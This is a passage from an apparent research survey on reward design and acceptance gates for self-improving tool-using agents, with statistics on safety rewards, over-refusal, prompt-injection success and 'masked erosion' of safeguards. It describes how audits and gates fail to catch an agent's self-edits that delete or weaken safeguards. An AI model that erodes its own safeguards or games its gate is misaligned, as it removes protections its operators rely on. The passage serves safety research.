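| Adjustable penalties, summed rewards | 0.743 |
| Adjustable penalties, separate scaling | 0.774 |

Training with the strict reward gave worse results than no further training. This reward gives zero to every run with a serious violation, so a run that barely commits one scores the same as a far worse run, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every run has one. The adjustable penalties didn't reach their targets either. The best version stayed within the drivable area in 92.8% of the test scenes, although training had aimed for 99%. Girgis and colleagues tested the method on driving, a simple grid world and school mathematics, so it may work differently for agents that use tools.

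Scaling each reward separately doesn't remove the trade-off between them. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that separate scaling is only an implicit way of weighting the rewards, and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other. Separate scaling also doesn't help in groups without a harmful run, because the runs don't differ in safety.

### Scoring the whole run

If harm is rare in ordinary work, designers can have the agent practise on tasks where it is likely. They can also score how the agent behaved along the way. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, did both. Their training set has 2,353 artificial tasks, of which 2,000 involve harmful requests, 235 are sensitive and 118 are harmless. The reward covers four dimensions:

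- tool-use safety: the agent avoids unauthorised tools and dangerous sequences of actions;
- argument safety: it gives its tools correct and harmless inputs;
- response safety: its reply to the user is safe, even if a tool returned something false or dangerous;
- helpfulness: it completes legitimate requests.

For each task, GPT-5.1 writes a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. Programs check all of them except whether a reply counts as a refusal, which a model decides. If pᵢ is the weighted share of criteria that a run meets in dimension i, its score there is rᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The combined reward is the weighted average

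R = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

with fixed weights for each type of task. Breaking an essential criterion brings a penalty score for the whole dimension. A run that hits the length limit gets −0.5, and a run whose final response contains no reasoning loses 0.6, because the model might otherwise learn to skip its reasoning.

Loye and colleagues used GRPO with groups of eight and compared the result with four other methods. The first rewards the model for following simple rules, such as refusing harmful requests without calling any tool. The second uses a guard model's single safe-or-unsafe verdict as the reward. The third, preference training, uses the best and worst of 12 stored responses to each task, as scored by the RUBAS reward. The fourth trains the model to imitate safe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each pair in the table gives the average risk over four safety benchmarks (lower is better), then function-calling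 accuracy, both as percentages.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 / 83.7 | 54.8 / 85.3 | 37.1 / 68.4 |
| Simple rules | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.4 / 81.2 | collapsed |
| Guard model | 26.0 / 79.2 | 27.7 / 82.3 | collapsed |
| Preferences | 37.6 / 60.7 | collapsed | collapsed |
| Imitation | 39.1 / 57.6 | 38.1 / 57.0 | 36.8 / 65.0 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 / 79.5 | 24.8 / 82.5 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

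"Collapsed" means that the model produced repetitive text or stopped calling tools, and did so again in two more training attempts. Such models can look very safe. For example, after preference training, GLM-4.7-Flash had an average risk of 6.9% but got no function calls right.

RUBAS clearly leads on the smallest model, but on Qwen3-14B it beats the simple rules by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. That model still followed 78% of direct prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in the user's prompt. None of the alternatives rewarded task success alone, so the experiment compares ways of rewarding safety but doesn't measure how much a combined reward improves on ordinary training.

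Loye and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time on Qwen3-8B. The overall safety score fell from 84.1% to 72.1% without response safety, and to 78.4% without tool-use safety. Removing argument safety raised the score to 90.3% but lowered function-calling accuracy by 3.8 points, so that dimension evidently worked more like a reward for competence than for safety.

### Comparing runs in pairs

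A score for a whole run can hide when things went wrong. An agent that follows a malicious instruction for several steps and then stops may end up with much the same score as one that refused immediately. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, therefore had a language model compare complete runs two at a time and choose the safer and more appropriate one. Their agent, MOSAIC, makes a plan, writes out a safety check if it considers one necessary, and then either acts or calls a refusal tool that ends the run. The reward is

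R = r_align + r_fmt − p_len.

GRPO samples four runs of each task, and the judge compares all six pairs. A win is worth 1 and a tie 0.5, so r_align lies between 0 and 3. The format term r_fmt adds up to 2 points for correctly structured output. The length penalty p_len is zero up to 400 tokens (short pieces of text) per turn and then rises steadily, so a turn of 1,200 tokens loses 2 points, the value of two wins.

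Pairwise comparison also helps when harm is rare. Even if none of the four runs does damage, the judge can prefer one that checked first over one that avoided damage only by luck. But the judge also has to rank bad runs, so if all four do harm, the least harmful still gets a positive score for alignment.

The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of about 2,000 harmless and harmful tasks, some with malicious instructions hidden in prompts or tool results. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues then tested the models on different benchmarks:

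| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on malicious tasks (0–1) | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Direct injections that succeed | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Indirect injections that succeed | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |

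The last two rows come from different benchmarks. Training made two models safer, but Phi-4 became more useful and less safe. Before training, Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless tasks, and training reduced its refusals of both harmless and harmful tasks. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues describe the training as adapting to each model's main weakness, though an operator who chose Phi-4 for its caution might disagree.

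They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a separate score for each run instead of comparisons. This version had a harm score of 0.14, against 0.09 with comparisons, and followed 51% of direct injections, against 42%. But it completed more harmless tasks, 89% against 84%, so the comparisons may have made the agent more cautious as well as more discerning.

RUBAS and MOSAIC both produce agents that researchers trained once on tasks and rewards of their choosing. Neither agent improves itself afterwards.

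### Keeping safety during self-training

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tested safety terms in models that improve themselves. They used two self-training methods, Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL. EVOL-RL applies GRPO to mathematics problems that the model generates. After 500 steps of EVOL-RL with no safety term, the refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma-2-2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama-3.2-1B.

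The first remedy added a safety reward. For it they used the cost model that Dai and colleagues had trained to predict harm, so the objective became

L = L_evol + λE[R_safe],

where L_evol is the original objective for self-training and E is the average over the model's outputs. This slowed the loss of refusals but also reduced the gains in ability.

The second remedy rewards nothing. It penalises changes inside the model:

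1. A tool called a transcoder breaks the activity in each layer down into many features, few of which are active at once.
2. For each feature, Liu, Fu and Ho estimate how much it contributes to a refusal, by multiplying its activity by the effect that a small change in it would have on the (log) probability of refusing.
3. The features that contribute most across a varied set of harmful prompts form the safety circuit, between 1.2% and 1.8% of the total.
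4. During self-training, the objective becomes L_evol − λL_anchor, where L_anchor measures how far the activity of those features has moved from its original level on 64 reference prompts.

With this anchor, all three models still refused more than 95% of harmful requests and gained about as much ability as without it. In a longer test of 5,000 steps, Gemma-2-2B refused 95.8% of harmful requests with the anchor and 61.2% without it. Its ability score was 45.4% with the anchor and 45.8% without it.

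The anchor has an important advantage over a reward because it acts at every update, even if the model's practice runs contain no harm. But it can only preserve what the original model already did, so it would not teach the cache agent to spare live entries if the agent had never done so. The circuit also explains refusals only in part, since Llama still refused 48.7% of harmful requests when the researchers switched the circuit off completely.

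Some details of the paper are inconsistent. It gives the strength of the anchor as λ = 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and reports the same refusal rate without an anchor, 69.85%, for two different models. In the safety tests, the models answered single questions and used no tools. A natural next experiment would be to add a safety reward or an anchor to a system like SEARL, whose agent writes its own tools.

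### Practising with faults and attacks

Like harm, tool faults are rare in ordinary training, so an agent seldom practises recovering from them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which between 0 and 10% of tool calls during training, chosen at random, returned a message that the tool was unavailable. The final success of a 3-billion-parameter model changed only slightly at low fault rates but fell clearly at 10%. So adding faults does not automatically improve an agent, and too many can hinder it from learning the task.

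Other methods teach recovery more directly. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) observes that small models often get stuck repeating a bad call after an error. Ordinary GRPO just gives the error a low reward. Fission-GRPO turns it into a new exercise, in which a trained simulator supplies a realistic error message and the model practises recovering from its own mistake. The exercise needs no connection to the real service.

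Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks can also improve recovery from errors. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) had two models continue the same 191 partial runs, each containing a failed tool call. The model trained with reinforcement learning corrected the call in 41.4% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the original model.

A reward for recovery also needs a safety term, because rewarding only eventual completion would encourage the duplicated actions that Mansoor and colleagues observed. *Bench2Robust* (2026) addresses a related problem by training agents on controlled tool failures and accepting a decision to stop as a valid response. If stopping isn't accepted, an agent facing a fault it can't overcome has an incentive to keep trying.

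Training on attacks has had mixed results. RUBAS reduced the success rate of instructions hidden in tool results from 5.5% to 0.1% on Qwen3-8B, while imitating safe runs raised it to 21.9%. MOSAIC's training included similar attacks, yet Phi-4 became more vulnerable to them. The attacks in these experiments came from fixed collections, so the results provide little evidence of how a trained agent would handle an attacker who adapts to it.

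### The cost of over-refusal

A model can easily earn a safety reward by refusing, and models tend to learn easy rewards first. Liu, Dong and colleagues saw this tendency when they rewarded a mathematics model for correct answers and for short ones. Within about 100 training steps, the model learned to keep its answers short, while its accuracy initially dropped. For a larger model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. It raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers that exceeded the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

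A designer could likewise reward safety on harmless tasks only if the agent also completes them. But like joint success, this would give an agent no credit for stopping when it has good reason to be unsure.

RUBAS limits over-refusal with its helpfulness dimension and its harmless training tasks. Suppose all four dimensions have equal weight and the agent refuses a harmless task. If the refusal passes every safety check and fails on helpfulness, it scores (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, the same as a completed task that fails one safety dimension entirely. The checklist can lower the refusal's score by requiring a particular tool call. If that is the only criterion for tool use, the refusal scores 0. Removing the helpfulness dimension lowered function-calling accuracy by 2.1 points and slightly raised safety, which suggests that the dimension restrains refusals. However, Loye and colleagues measured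 usefulness by function-calling accuracy, which reflects over-refusal only indirectly.

MOSAIC relies on the judge to prefer a completed harmless task to a needless refusal. This worked very well for Phi-4, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking's refusal rate on harmless tasks rose from 13% to 23%. The agent's structure may be partly responsible. When Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same safety check and refusal tool without any training, its refusal rate rose from 0 to 91% on harmful tasks and from 0 to 24% on harmless ones.

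With circuit anchors, over-refusal depends on the anchor's strength. Liu, Fu and Ho chose a strength that kept refusals of harmless questions below 18%, and found that these refusals rose sharply at higher strengths. Refusing nearly one harmless question in five would still be a serious drawback for most services.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent's weights unchanged and instead uses GRPO to train a separate guard model that checks each tool call before it runs. The guard's reward starts at 1 and loses a third for each wrong judgement about whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe. When the guard flags a call, the agent gets an explanation and can try another way, whereas older systems would end the task. This reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised completion of harmless tasks under attack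 by about 10%. With such a guard, the cache agent could respond to a blocked wildcard command by trying a narrower one and still complete the ticket.

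## Accepting or rejecting an agent's changes to itself

When an agent edits its harness instead of its weights, the acceptance gate compares the old version (the parent) with the new one (the child). A combined score, like those that Yu and colleagues compared in secure coding, settles what the gate measures, but the gate also needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. In rough order of strictness, a gate can accept a child only if

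1. it scores higher than its parent on a batch of tasks;
2. it scores higher by more than luck would explain, with both agents attempting the same tasks;
3. it also still solves all or most of the tasks that its parent solved;
4. it also does no harm that its parent didn't do;
5. it would also stay safe after losing any one of its safeguards.

Real gates mix these conditions. Some forbid new harm without testing for luck, for example.

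### Keeping any higher score

According to *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), nearly all self-improving agents use a greedy rule that keeps any edit with a higher score. A run may apply this rule hundreds of times to the same small set of tasks, and each time a worthless edit can pass by luck. A researcher who tests hundreds of hypotheses on one dataset and publishes every positive result has the same problem. In *Masked Erosion*, So and colleagues found that the greedy rule, applied to batches of 40 tasks, accepted 40% of edits that changed nothing.

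ZayxShawn's agents were small Qwen2.5 models that edited their own prompts, mostly for school mathematics. The gate compared scores on 40 tasks, and 120 separate tasks showed afterwards whether each accepted change had helped. In one experiment, the agents' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. The greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on the separate tasks. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy over a run. The largest, with 3 billion, lost no accuracy, even though none of its accepted changes had helped. Greedy acceptance wasted effort in every case, but the amount of accuracy lost seems to depend on how fragile the agent is.

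### Testing for luck

If parent and child attempt different tasks, one of them may simply get easier ones. A paired test gives both the same tasks and counts only those where the results differ. Call a task a win if only the child solves it and a loss if only the parent does. If the child is no better than its parent, each of these tasks is at best a coin toss for the child, so the gate can calculate how often luck would produce a record at least this good. Luck would produce five or more wins in eight such tasks 36% of the time. It would produce five wins and no losses only 3.1% of the time, which passes the usual 5% threshold. (Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test.)

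The PACE gate makes the comparison one task at a time, as a series of bets on the child. It starts with a wealth of E = 1 and updates it after every win or loss:

E ← E × (1 + b(2x − 1)),

where x is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and b is the share of the wealth at stake. With b = 0.5, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it. The gate accepts the child as soon as E reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% threshold, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

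If the child is no better than its parent, these bets are fair at best, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 1 in 20, a gambler who stopped there would expect to end up with more than 1. The chance of ever accepting a child that is no better than its parent is therefore at most 5%, however often the gate checks the result. This lets the gate stop early, and in one experiment it ran 1,712 problems, compared with 2,080 for the greedy gate.

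The drawback is that PACE needs stronger evidence than an ordinary paired test. Without any losses, PACE needs eight wins to reach a wealth of 20, while the ordinary test needs only five wins. After one loss, PACE needs ten wins and the ordinary test seven. On 40 tasks, eight wins amount to 20 percentage points, so PACE will often miss a small improvement.

ZayxShawn also planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it was one large improvement among many useless edits. In all five runs, PACE accepted only the removal. With the 3-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy by 74 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The greedy gate raised it by 54 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30, because it sometimes also accepted a damaging edit. An ordinary paired test did as well as PACE here. When the possible improvement was smaller, about 18 points,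 PACE raised accuracy by 14.

The 5% limit applies to each decision, not to a whole run. If a loop proposes 100 useless changes, PACE may accept about five. The proof also doesn't cover a loop that keeps reusing the same 40 tasks to come up with new edits. ZayxShawn treats that as a question for experiments, which so far cover only prompt edits by one family of small models.

### Protecting tasks the agent already solves

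A change that brings a real gain on average can still make an agent worse on some tasks. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, studied SkillOpt, a system that edits an agent's written skill document and keeps any edit that raises the average score. They measured the regression rate, the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks. The rate ranged from 38.7% to 45.6% across four models on OfficeQA, a benchmark of enterprise questions, and from 2.5% to 9.6% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation.

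Their own gate counts wins (w) and losses (ℓ) separately and accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

- w − λℓ > 0, where λ is at least 1 and says how many wins it takes to make up for one loss;
- p < α, where p is the probability of at least w wins in w + ℓ tasks if each had a chance of λ/(1 + λ) of being a win;
- ℓ/n ≤ τ, where n is the number of tasks the parent solved and τ is the largest share that the child may break.

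The fraction λ/(1 + λ) is the break-even point. With λ = 2, two wins cancel one loss, so a child has to win more than two thirds of the tasks on which the agents differ. At the 5% level, it needs eight wins if it has no losses and twelve if it has one. With λ = 1, these numbers fall to five and seven, as in the ordinary paired test.

With the same optimizer proposing the edits and the same budget, SAGE reduced the regression rate to zero on three of the five benchmarks for all four models. A gate that accepts nothing also has a regression rate of zero, so the final scores are better evidence. SAGE's final scores were higher than SkillOpt's in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.73 points on average. Comparing wins and losses task by task provided 6.20 of those points, and the significance test added the rest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test, like the one in PACE,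 controls the error of a single comparison, while the loop reuses its validation tasks at every step.

Cai and colleagues worked out in theory how large a gain has to be to make up for possible losses. Let Z be the share of users' tasks that the parent fails. Let g be the child's gain on those tasks, expressed as a contribution to its average reward over all tasks. Let δ be the largest average change, up or down, that the gate permits on the tasks the parent used to pass. The child is then better overall whenever

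g > (1 − Z)δ,

because the right-hand side is the most that the child could lose on previously successful tasks. If the cache agent fails 20% of its tickets and δ is 0.05, it could lose up to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. An edit that fixes more than a fifth of the failing tickets would make up for that.

A gate only has estimates of these quantities, so Cai and colleagues also allow for errors. If τ is now the smallest estimated gain that the gate accepts, their rule requires

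τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0,

where Z is an estimate and the three ε terms limit the errors in estimating the gain, the failure rate and the change on solved tasks. If each error could be as large as 0.02, τ would have to exceed 0.077, so the edit would have to fix nearly two fifths of the failing tickets. Estimating the failure rate alone that precisely takes about 1,500 tickets.

The guarantee for each accepted change can be extended to a whole run. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to no more than 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that the final agent has improved by at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each accepted step. For example, a run of 50 steps could allow an error probability of 0.1% per step. The evaluator also has to collect fresh results for the new parent after every accepted change.

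The rule stops working once the agent is good enough. It can't approve any further improvement when the average reward reaches

1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε,

where ε combines the estimation errors. With δ = 0.05 and a combined error of 0.08, an agent that earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure would get stuck at a success rate of about 88%. Cai and colleagues propose another rule for this stage, which estimates the child's actual losses instead of assuming the largest permitted loss.

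A gate can accept a good change only if the loop proposes one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a change that qualifies, ten attempts have only a 40% chance of producing at least one.

### Whether failure feedback steers the edits

Feedback about failures is supposed to improve those odds. Rong He (2026) tested this in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, using the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In most rounds, that system bases the next edit on a randomly chosen task that the parent failed, so the logs resemble a randomised experiment. If the failure guides the edit, the child should solve the chosen task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

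In 145 edits, the child solved the chosen task 12 times (8.3%), compared with an expected 16.4 if the choice had made no difference. Children solved 11.6% of the other tasks, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). The test had an 89% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage, so it probably rules out a large effect but not a small one.

The feedback may still have been useful. The system's instructions call for improvements that aren't specific to the failed task, and an edit that helped equally with all failures would give the chosen task no advantage over the others. For instance, three different failures led to the same proposal to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

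Judging from the logs, selection seems to matter a great deal. A typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 SWE-bench tasks and broke about 6. In simulations by He, individual edits could help or hurt but had no effect on average, and the system's own rules determined which agents survived. The median best score in these simulations was 51%, compared with 50% for the real system. The simulations took the spread of the effects from the same logs, so they show only that selection could explain the rise. But a real run in which every working child replaced its parent, whatever its score, started at 20% and never rose above 23.3%.

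Feedback had a clearer effect in controlled experiments where small models revised their own instructions. Qwen3-4B fixed a failure 20 percentage points more often after feedback on that failure than after feedback on a similar one. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points, which could be due to chance. But fixing the failure that the feedback addressed did not reliably improve accuracy on new questions.

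If an agent's edits to itself break almost as much as they fix, what the agent becomes depends heavily on the gate that accepts or rejects them. Any property the gate doesn't measure is then exposed to a long series of edits, with no check to reject the harmful ones.

### Vetoing new harm

A harm veto checks for harm as well as comparing task scores, and rejects a child agent that does harm where its parent did none. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule for robots, in which a new memory or skill can influence later actions only after it has reproduced a success and passed a paired safety check.

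*SHE* turns the rule around because its loop exists to improve safeguards. Write S for the safety score and U for how useful the agent is on its tasks. An edit replaces the best harness so far only if

S(new) > S(best) and U(new) ≥ U(best).

Before this comparison, a model checks that the edit isn't a shortcut, such as removing an ability the agent needs. The loop ran for 20 rounds on 15 tasks, each in a normal version and five versions with attacks. On 185 other tasks, the share of successful attacks then fell from 8.6% to 5.5%, while the agent's usefulness score under attack rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. The researchers' initial harness had already reduced successful attacks from 34.6% to 8.6%, so most of the safety came from that harness's design, and the loop mainly made the agent more useful.

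SHE's rule rejects a new safeguard if measured usefulness falls at all. If asking owners made the cache agent complete one fewer ticket, the rule would reject that safeguard no matter how many live entries it saved. When usefulness doesn't fall, any rise in the safety score is enough for acceptance, so a safeguard could pass by luck. The results on separate tasks are some evidence that the improvement was not all luck.

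### Why a lost safeguard can go unnoticed

A harm veto works only if harm shows up in the audit. So and colleagues studied what happens when several safeguards prevent the same harm, as they often do in real harnesses. One of their two environments is OpsSim, the simulated service with the cache tickets. Its four safeguards are instructions to stay within the ticket's scope, ask the owner before deleting, use administrator rights only after a permission error, and do a trial run before any wildcard deletion.

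The other environment is AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps. Its notes contain login details, and in some tasks the researchers set a trap by including another person's working login. The four safeguards are

- a label on each note that names its owner;
- a rule to use a login from the notes only if it matches the user's own;
- a check after logging in that the account is the right one;
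- a general warning never to act on another person's account.

So and colleagues measured how often an agent did harm under all 16 combinations of four safeguards. They called a combination protected if the agent did harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in AppWorld, the owner label and the matching rule each met this threshold on their own. The other two safeguards reduced harm, but not enough to meet it.

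If an edit deletes the owner label, the matching rule still blocks the harm, and an audit finds almost nothing. So and colleagues call such a deletion masked. What the agent has lost is margin, the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would let harm rise above the permitted level. For a protected set of safeguards T,

m(T) = the smallest number of deletions that leads from T to a subset T′ with h(T′) > 0.05.

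With all four AppWorld safeguards in place, the margin is 2, because deleting both the owner label and the matching rule pushes harm over the limit. The margin stays at 2 if only the account check is deleted, but falls to 1 if only the owner label is deleted, even though the agent behaves almost exactly as before.

The chance of catching a masked deletion is easy to work out. The new agent is still protected, so it does harm in at most 5% of trap tasks, and the share of tasks with new harm can't be higher than that. An audit of k independent trap tasks therefore catches the deletion with a probability of at most

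1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

which is 0.19 for k = 4. In practice the odds were worse. Deletions that left the agent protected caused new harm in only 1.6% of AppWorld trap tasks, so an audit of four would catch one about 6% of the time. If the new harm were 0.8%, the audit would need about 200 trap tasks to catch it four times in five.

### Masked erosion in 411 loops

So and colleagues then ran 411 improvement loops, most of them for up to eight rounds, under ten gate rules. In 393 loops, the proposed change in every round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard, and they recorded whether the gate allowed it. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. The batches usually had 40 tasks, each with a 10% chance of being a trap, so a batch contained about four traps.

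The table shows results for five gates in AppWorld, with six loops each. Every gate except the paired test also required a score higher than the parent's. The last two columns show how the final harnesses did on new tasks.

| Gate | Loops left unprotected | Average final margin | Harm under Qwen3-30B | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Significant paired difference | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |
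| Veto, auditing the batch's trap tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Veto, auditing 120 runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Every single removal must be safe | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |

The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, and four of its six loops ended without any safeguards. The agents gained nothing from this. The initial harness had completed 40% of harmless tasks. A gate modelled on Self-Harness, which requires a child to do no worse on either half of the batch, accepted 44% of the proposed deletions, and two of its six loops ended without any safeguards.

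These deletions had little effect on task success, so luck mostly decided which ones a lenient gate accepted. So and colleagues call this drift, a term from population genetics. A paired test mostly prevents drift and accepted only 4% of the deletions, but it protects safeguards by rejecting almost every change. In a simulated comparison, it accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time, while the greedy gate accepted it 96% of the time. With its threshold relaxed from 5% to 20%, the paired test accepted the improvement 54% of the time, but it also accepted 17% of masked deletions.

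Both harm vetoes stopped most of the deletions that would have left the agent unprotected, but they didn't prevent the loss of margin. With 120 audited runs for each harness, no loop ended with an unprotected agent, yet five of the six final harnesses were one deletion away from leaving it unprotected.

### When a safeguard costs task success

A paired test offers much less protection when deleting a safeguard really raises the score. In OpsSim, each ticket had a limit on the number of steps, and following the safeguards used some of them. With three steps per ticket, the DeepSeek agent completed 30% of harmless tickets with all four safeguards and 100% without any. Across four models under this limit, the paired test left 19 of 30 loops unprotected, compared with 28 of 30 for the greedy gate. The test worked as intended, since the gains were real, but the score didn't include the harm that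 the safeguards prevented.

Larger batches made the loops more likely to delete a safeguard. So and colleagues varied how many harmless tickets the rule about asking owners would block by having some owners never reply. When the rule blocked 15% of harmless tickets, all six loops with 20-task batches kept their protection, and all six with 40-task batches lost it. This happened because more data makes the paired test better at detecting real gains, including those from deleting a safeguard. On 20 tasks, deleting the rule yields about three wins and no losses, which chance would produce 12.5% of the time. On 40 tasks, it yields about six wins and no losses, which chance would produce only 1.6% of the time.

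With 120-task batches, loops lost protection even at a cost of 3%. This result is less certain because the gate drew its batches from only 60 harmless and 60 trap tasks and counted a task again each time it was repeated. If the gate had counted each task once, it would have rejected 4 of the 10 deletions it accepted.

### Harm under a weaker model

Losing safety margin does no harm until something else changes, such as the model. In one AppWorld loop, a gate that audited every trap task in its batch accepted three deletions from the harness after finding no new harm. The final harness kept only the matching rule. With that harness, the agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs using DeepSeek, but in 57.5% using Qwen3-30B, a weaker model.

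The models relied on different safeguards. Qwen3-30B mainly followed the owner label. It misused logins in 2 of 200 runs with the label and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with the label alone, and in 89 of 200 without the label. The matching rule was an adequate replacement for the label with DeepSeek but not with Qwen3-30B. If an operator switches to a cheaper model without repeating the audit, a harness with a clean record could therefore fail to prevent login misuse.

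So and colleagues compared only final harnesses that were still safe when run with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, harnesses from the more lenient gates allowed harm in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for harnesses from the paired test. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap was only 2.5 percentage points and could be zero. Qwen3-30B completed only about 5% of harmless AppWorld tasks, so few operators would want to use it for this work. The danger would be more serious with a model that is good enough to deploy but still depends on a deleted safeguard.

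Similar problems can arise even if the safeguards stay in place. So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer with a greedy gate, three times and scored it on task success alone. All three final harnesses kept the login rules word for word and caused no harm when run with DeepSeek, but two had gained an instruction to log in with the stored details whenever needed. With Qwen3-30B, the agent misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one of those harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original. These numbers are small, but checking that the safeguards were still there would not have revealed the change.

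### Two remedies and their costs

A simpler remedy is to freeze the text of the safeguards and let the loop edit everything else. In four AppWorld loops where a model rewrote the harness freely, freezing preserved all four safeguards. Harm with Qwen3-30B was 1.9%, and these harnesses completed more harmless tasks than those from any other group of free-form loops. In OpsSim with three steps, freezing only the rule about asking owners kept all six loops protected but lowered completion of harmless tickets by 5 points.

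However, someone has to decide which text to freeze, and new text can undermine the frozen text. One of the four AppWorld harnesses gained a tip that discouraged extra account checks. Freezing also prevents the loop from improving a bad safeguard.

The other remedy is the strictest gate in the table. For every proposed child, it removes each remaining safeguard in turn and runs each reduced version on 30 trap tasks. It accepts the child only if all the reduced versions stay within the harm limit. With perfect measurement, every accepted child would have a margin of at least 2. The actual average margin was 1.33, presumably because 30 runs are often too few to distinguish a harm rate just above 5% from one just below it.

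This gate had little effect on task success in AppWorld. In OpsSim with three steps, it kept three of the four safeguards, which lowered completion of harmless tickets by 35 points. The gate also tests whether each safeguard matters but does not compare its wording. In all three loops where a model could rewrite the text freely, the gate allowed the matching rule to become weaker.

So and colleagues' main conclusion is that developers should keep essential safeguards out of the loop's reach and repeat the audit after changing the model. That seems sensible, but their experiments don't show how often masked erosion happens in practice. The researchers planted nearly all the deletions themselves, and models that could edit freely rarely deleted a safeguard outright, though they did loosen some. On their own, the rewritten safeguards let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals.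 Each environment also covers only one kind of harm.

Strong models also avoid many harms without being told to. In a customer-service benchmark, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes to customers' data, even after the researchers deleted the rule requiring it. Of the researchers' 177 preregistered predictions, 113 held and 49 failed. The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact costs at which each gate stopped protecting the agent.

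### Accepted updates that lower the true score

So and colleagues' gates missed harm that the current model didn't cause. A gate can also miss a decline in the ability it tests. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) first prove that no automatic gate can be perfect if agents may run with no time limit. Suppose a gate always reaches a decision, and accepts every true improvement and nothing else. Someone could then write a child that runs this gate on itself, answers wrongly if the gate accepts it, and answers correctly if the gate rejects it. Either decision about this child would be a mistake.

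A time limit removes this problem. The gate can test every candidate up to the limit and accept only those that score higher within it, so it is sound, meaning that every accepted child really does have a higher score under the limit. But a series of such updates can still make the agent worse. An example with ten tasks shows how:

1. The first agent solves all ten tasks but takes too long on each. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10.
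2. An update makes the agent fast on one task and wrong on another. The measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9.
3. Four more updates do the same with other tasks. The measured score ends at 5, and so does the true score.

With 2k tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k, even if nobody attacks the gate.

Checking for losses on solved tasks wouldn't help, because the tasks that the agent stops solving had already counted as failures. An update that made the agent fast on five tasks and wrong on five others would have five wins and no losses, enough to pass a paired test at the 5% level.

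The example is artificial, since few people would start with an agent that exceeds every time limit, but OpsSim contains a milder version of the problem. With three steps per ticket, safeguards lowered the score, so deleting them looked like an improvement. With four steps, the DeepSeek agent completed every harmless calibration ticket with any combination of safeguards. A gate that allowed four steps would therefore have measured no gain from the deletions.

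Moser and colleagues recommend something close to this. A loop can save time by keeping a tight limit for routine decisions, and periodically repeat the evaluation with a larger limit. It is still an open question how quickly the true score could fall between those checks if the mechanism that proposes changes adapts to their schedule.

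## How agents game combined scores

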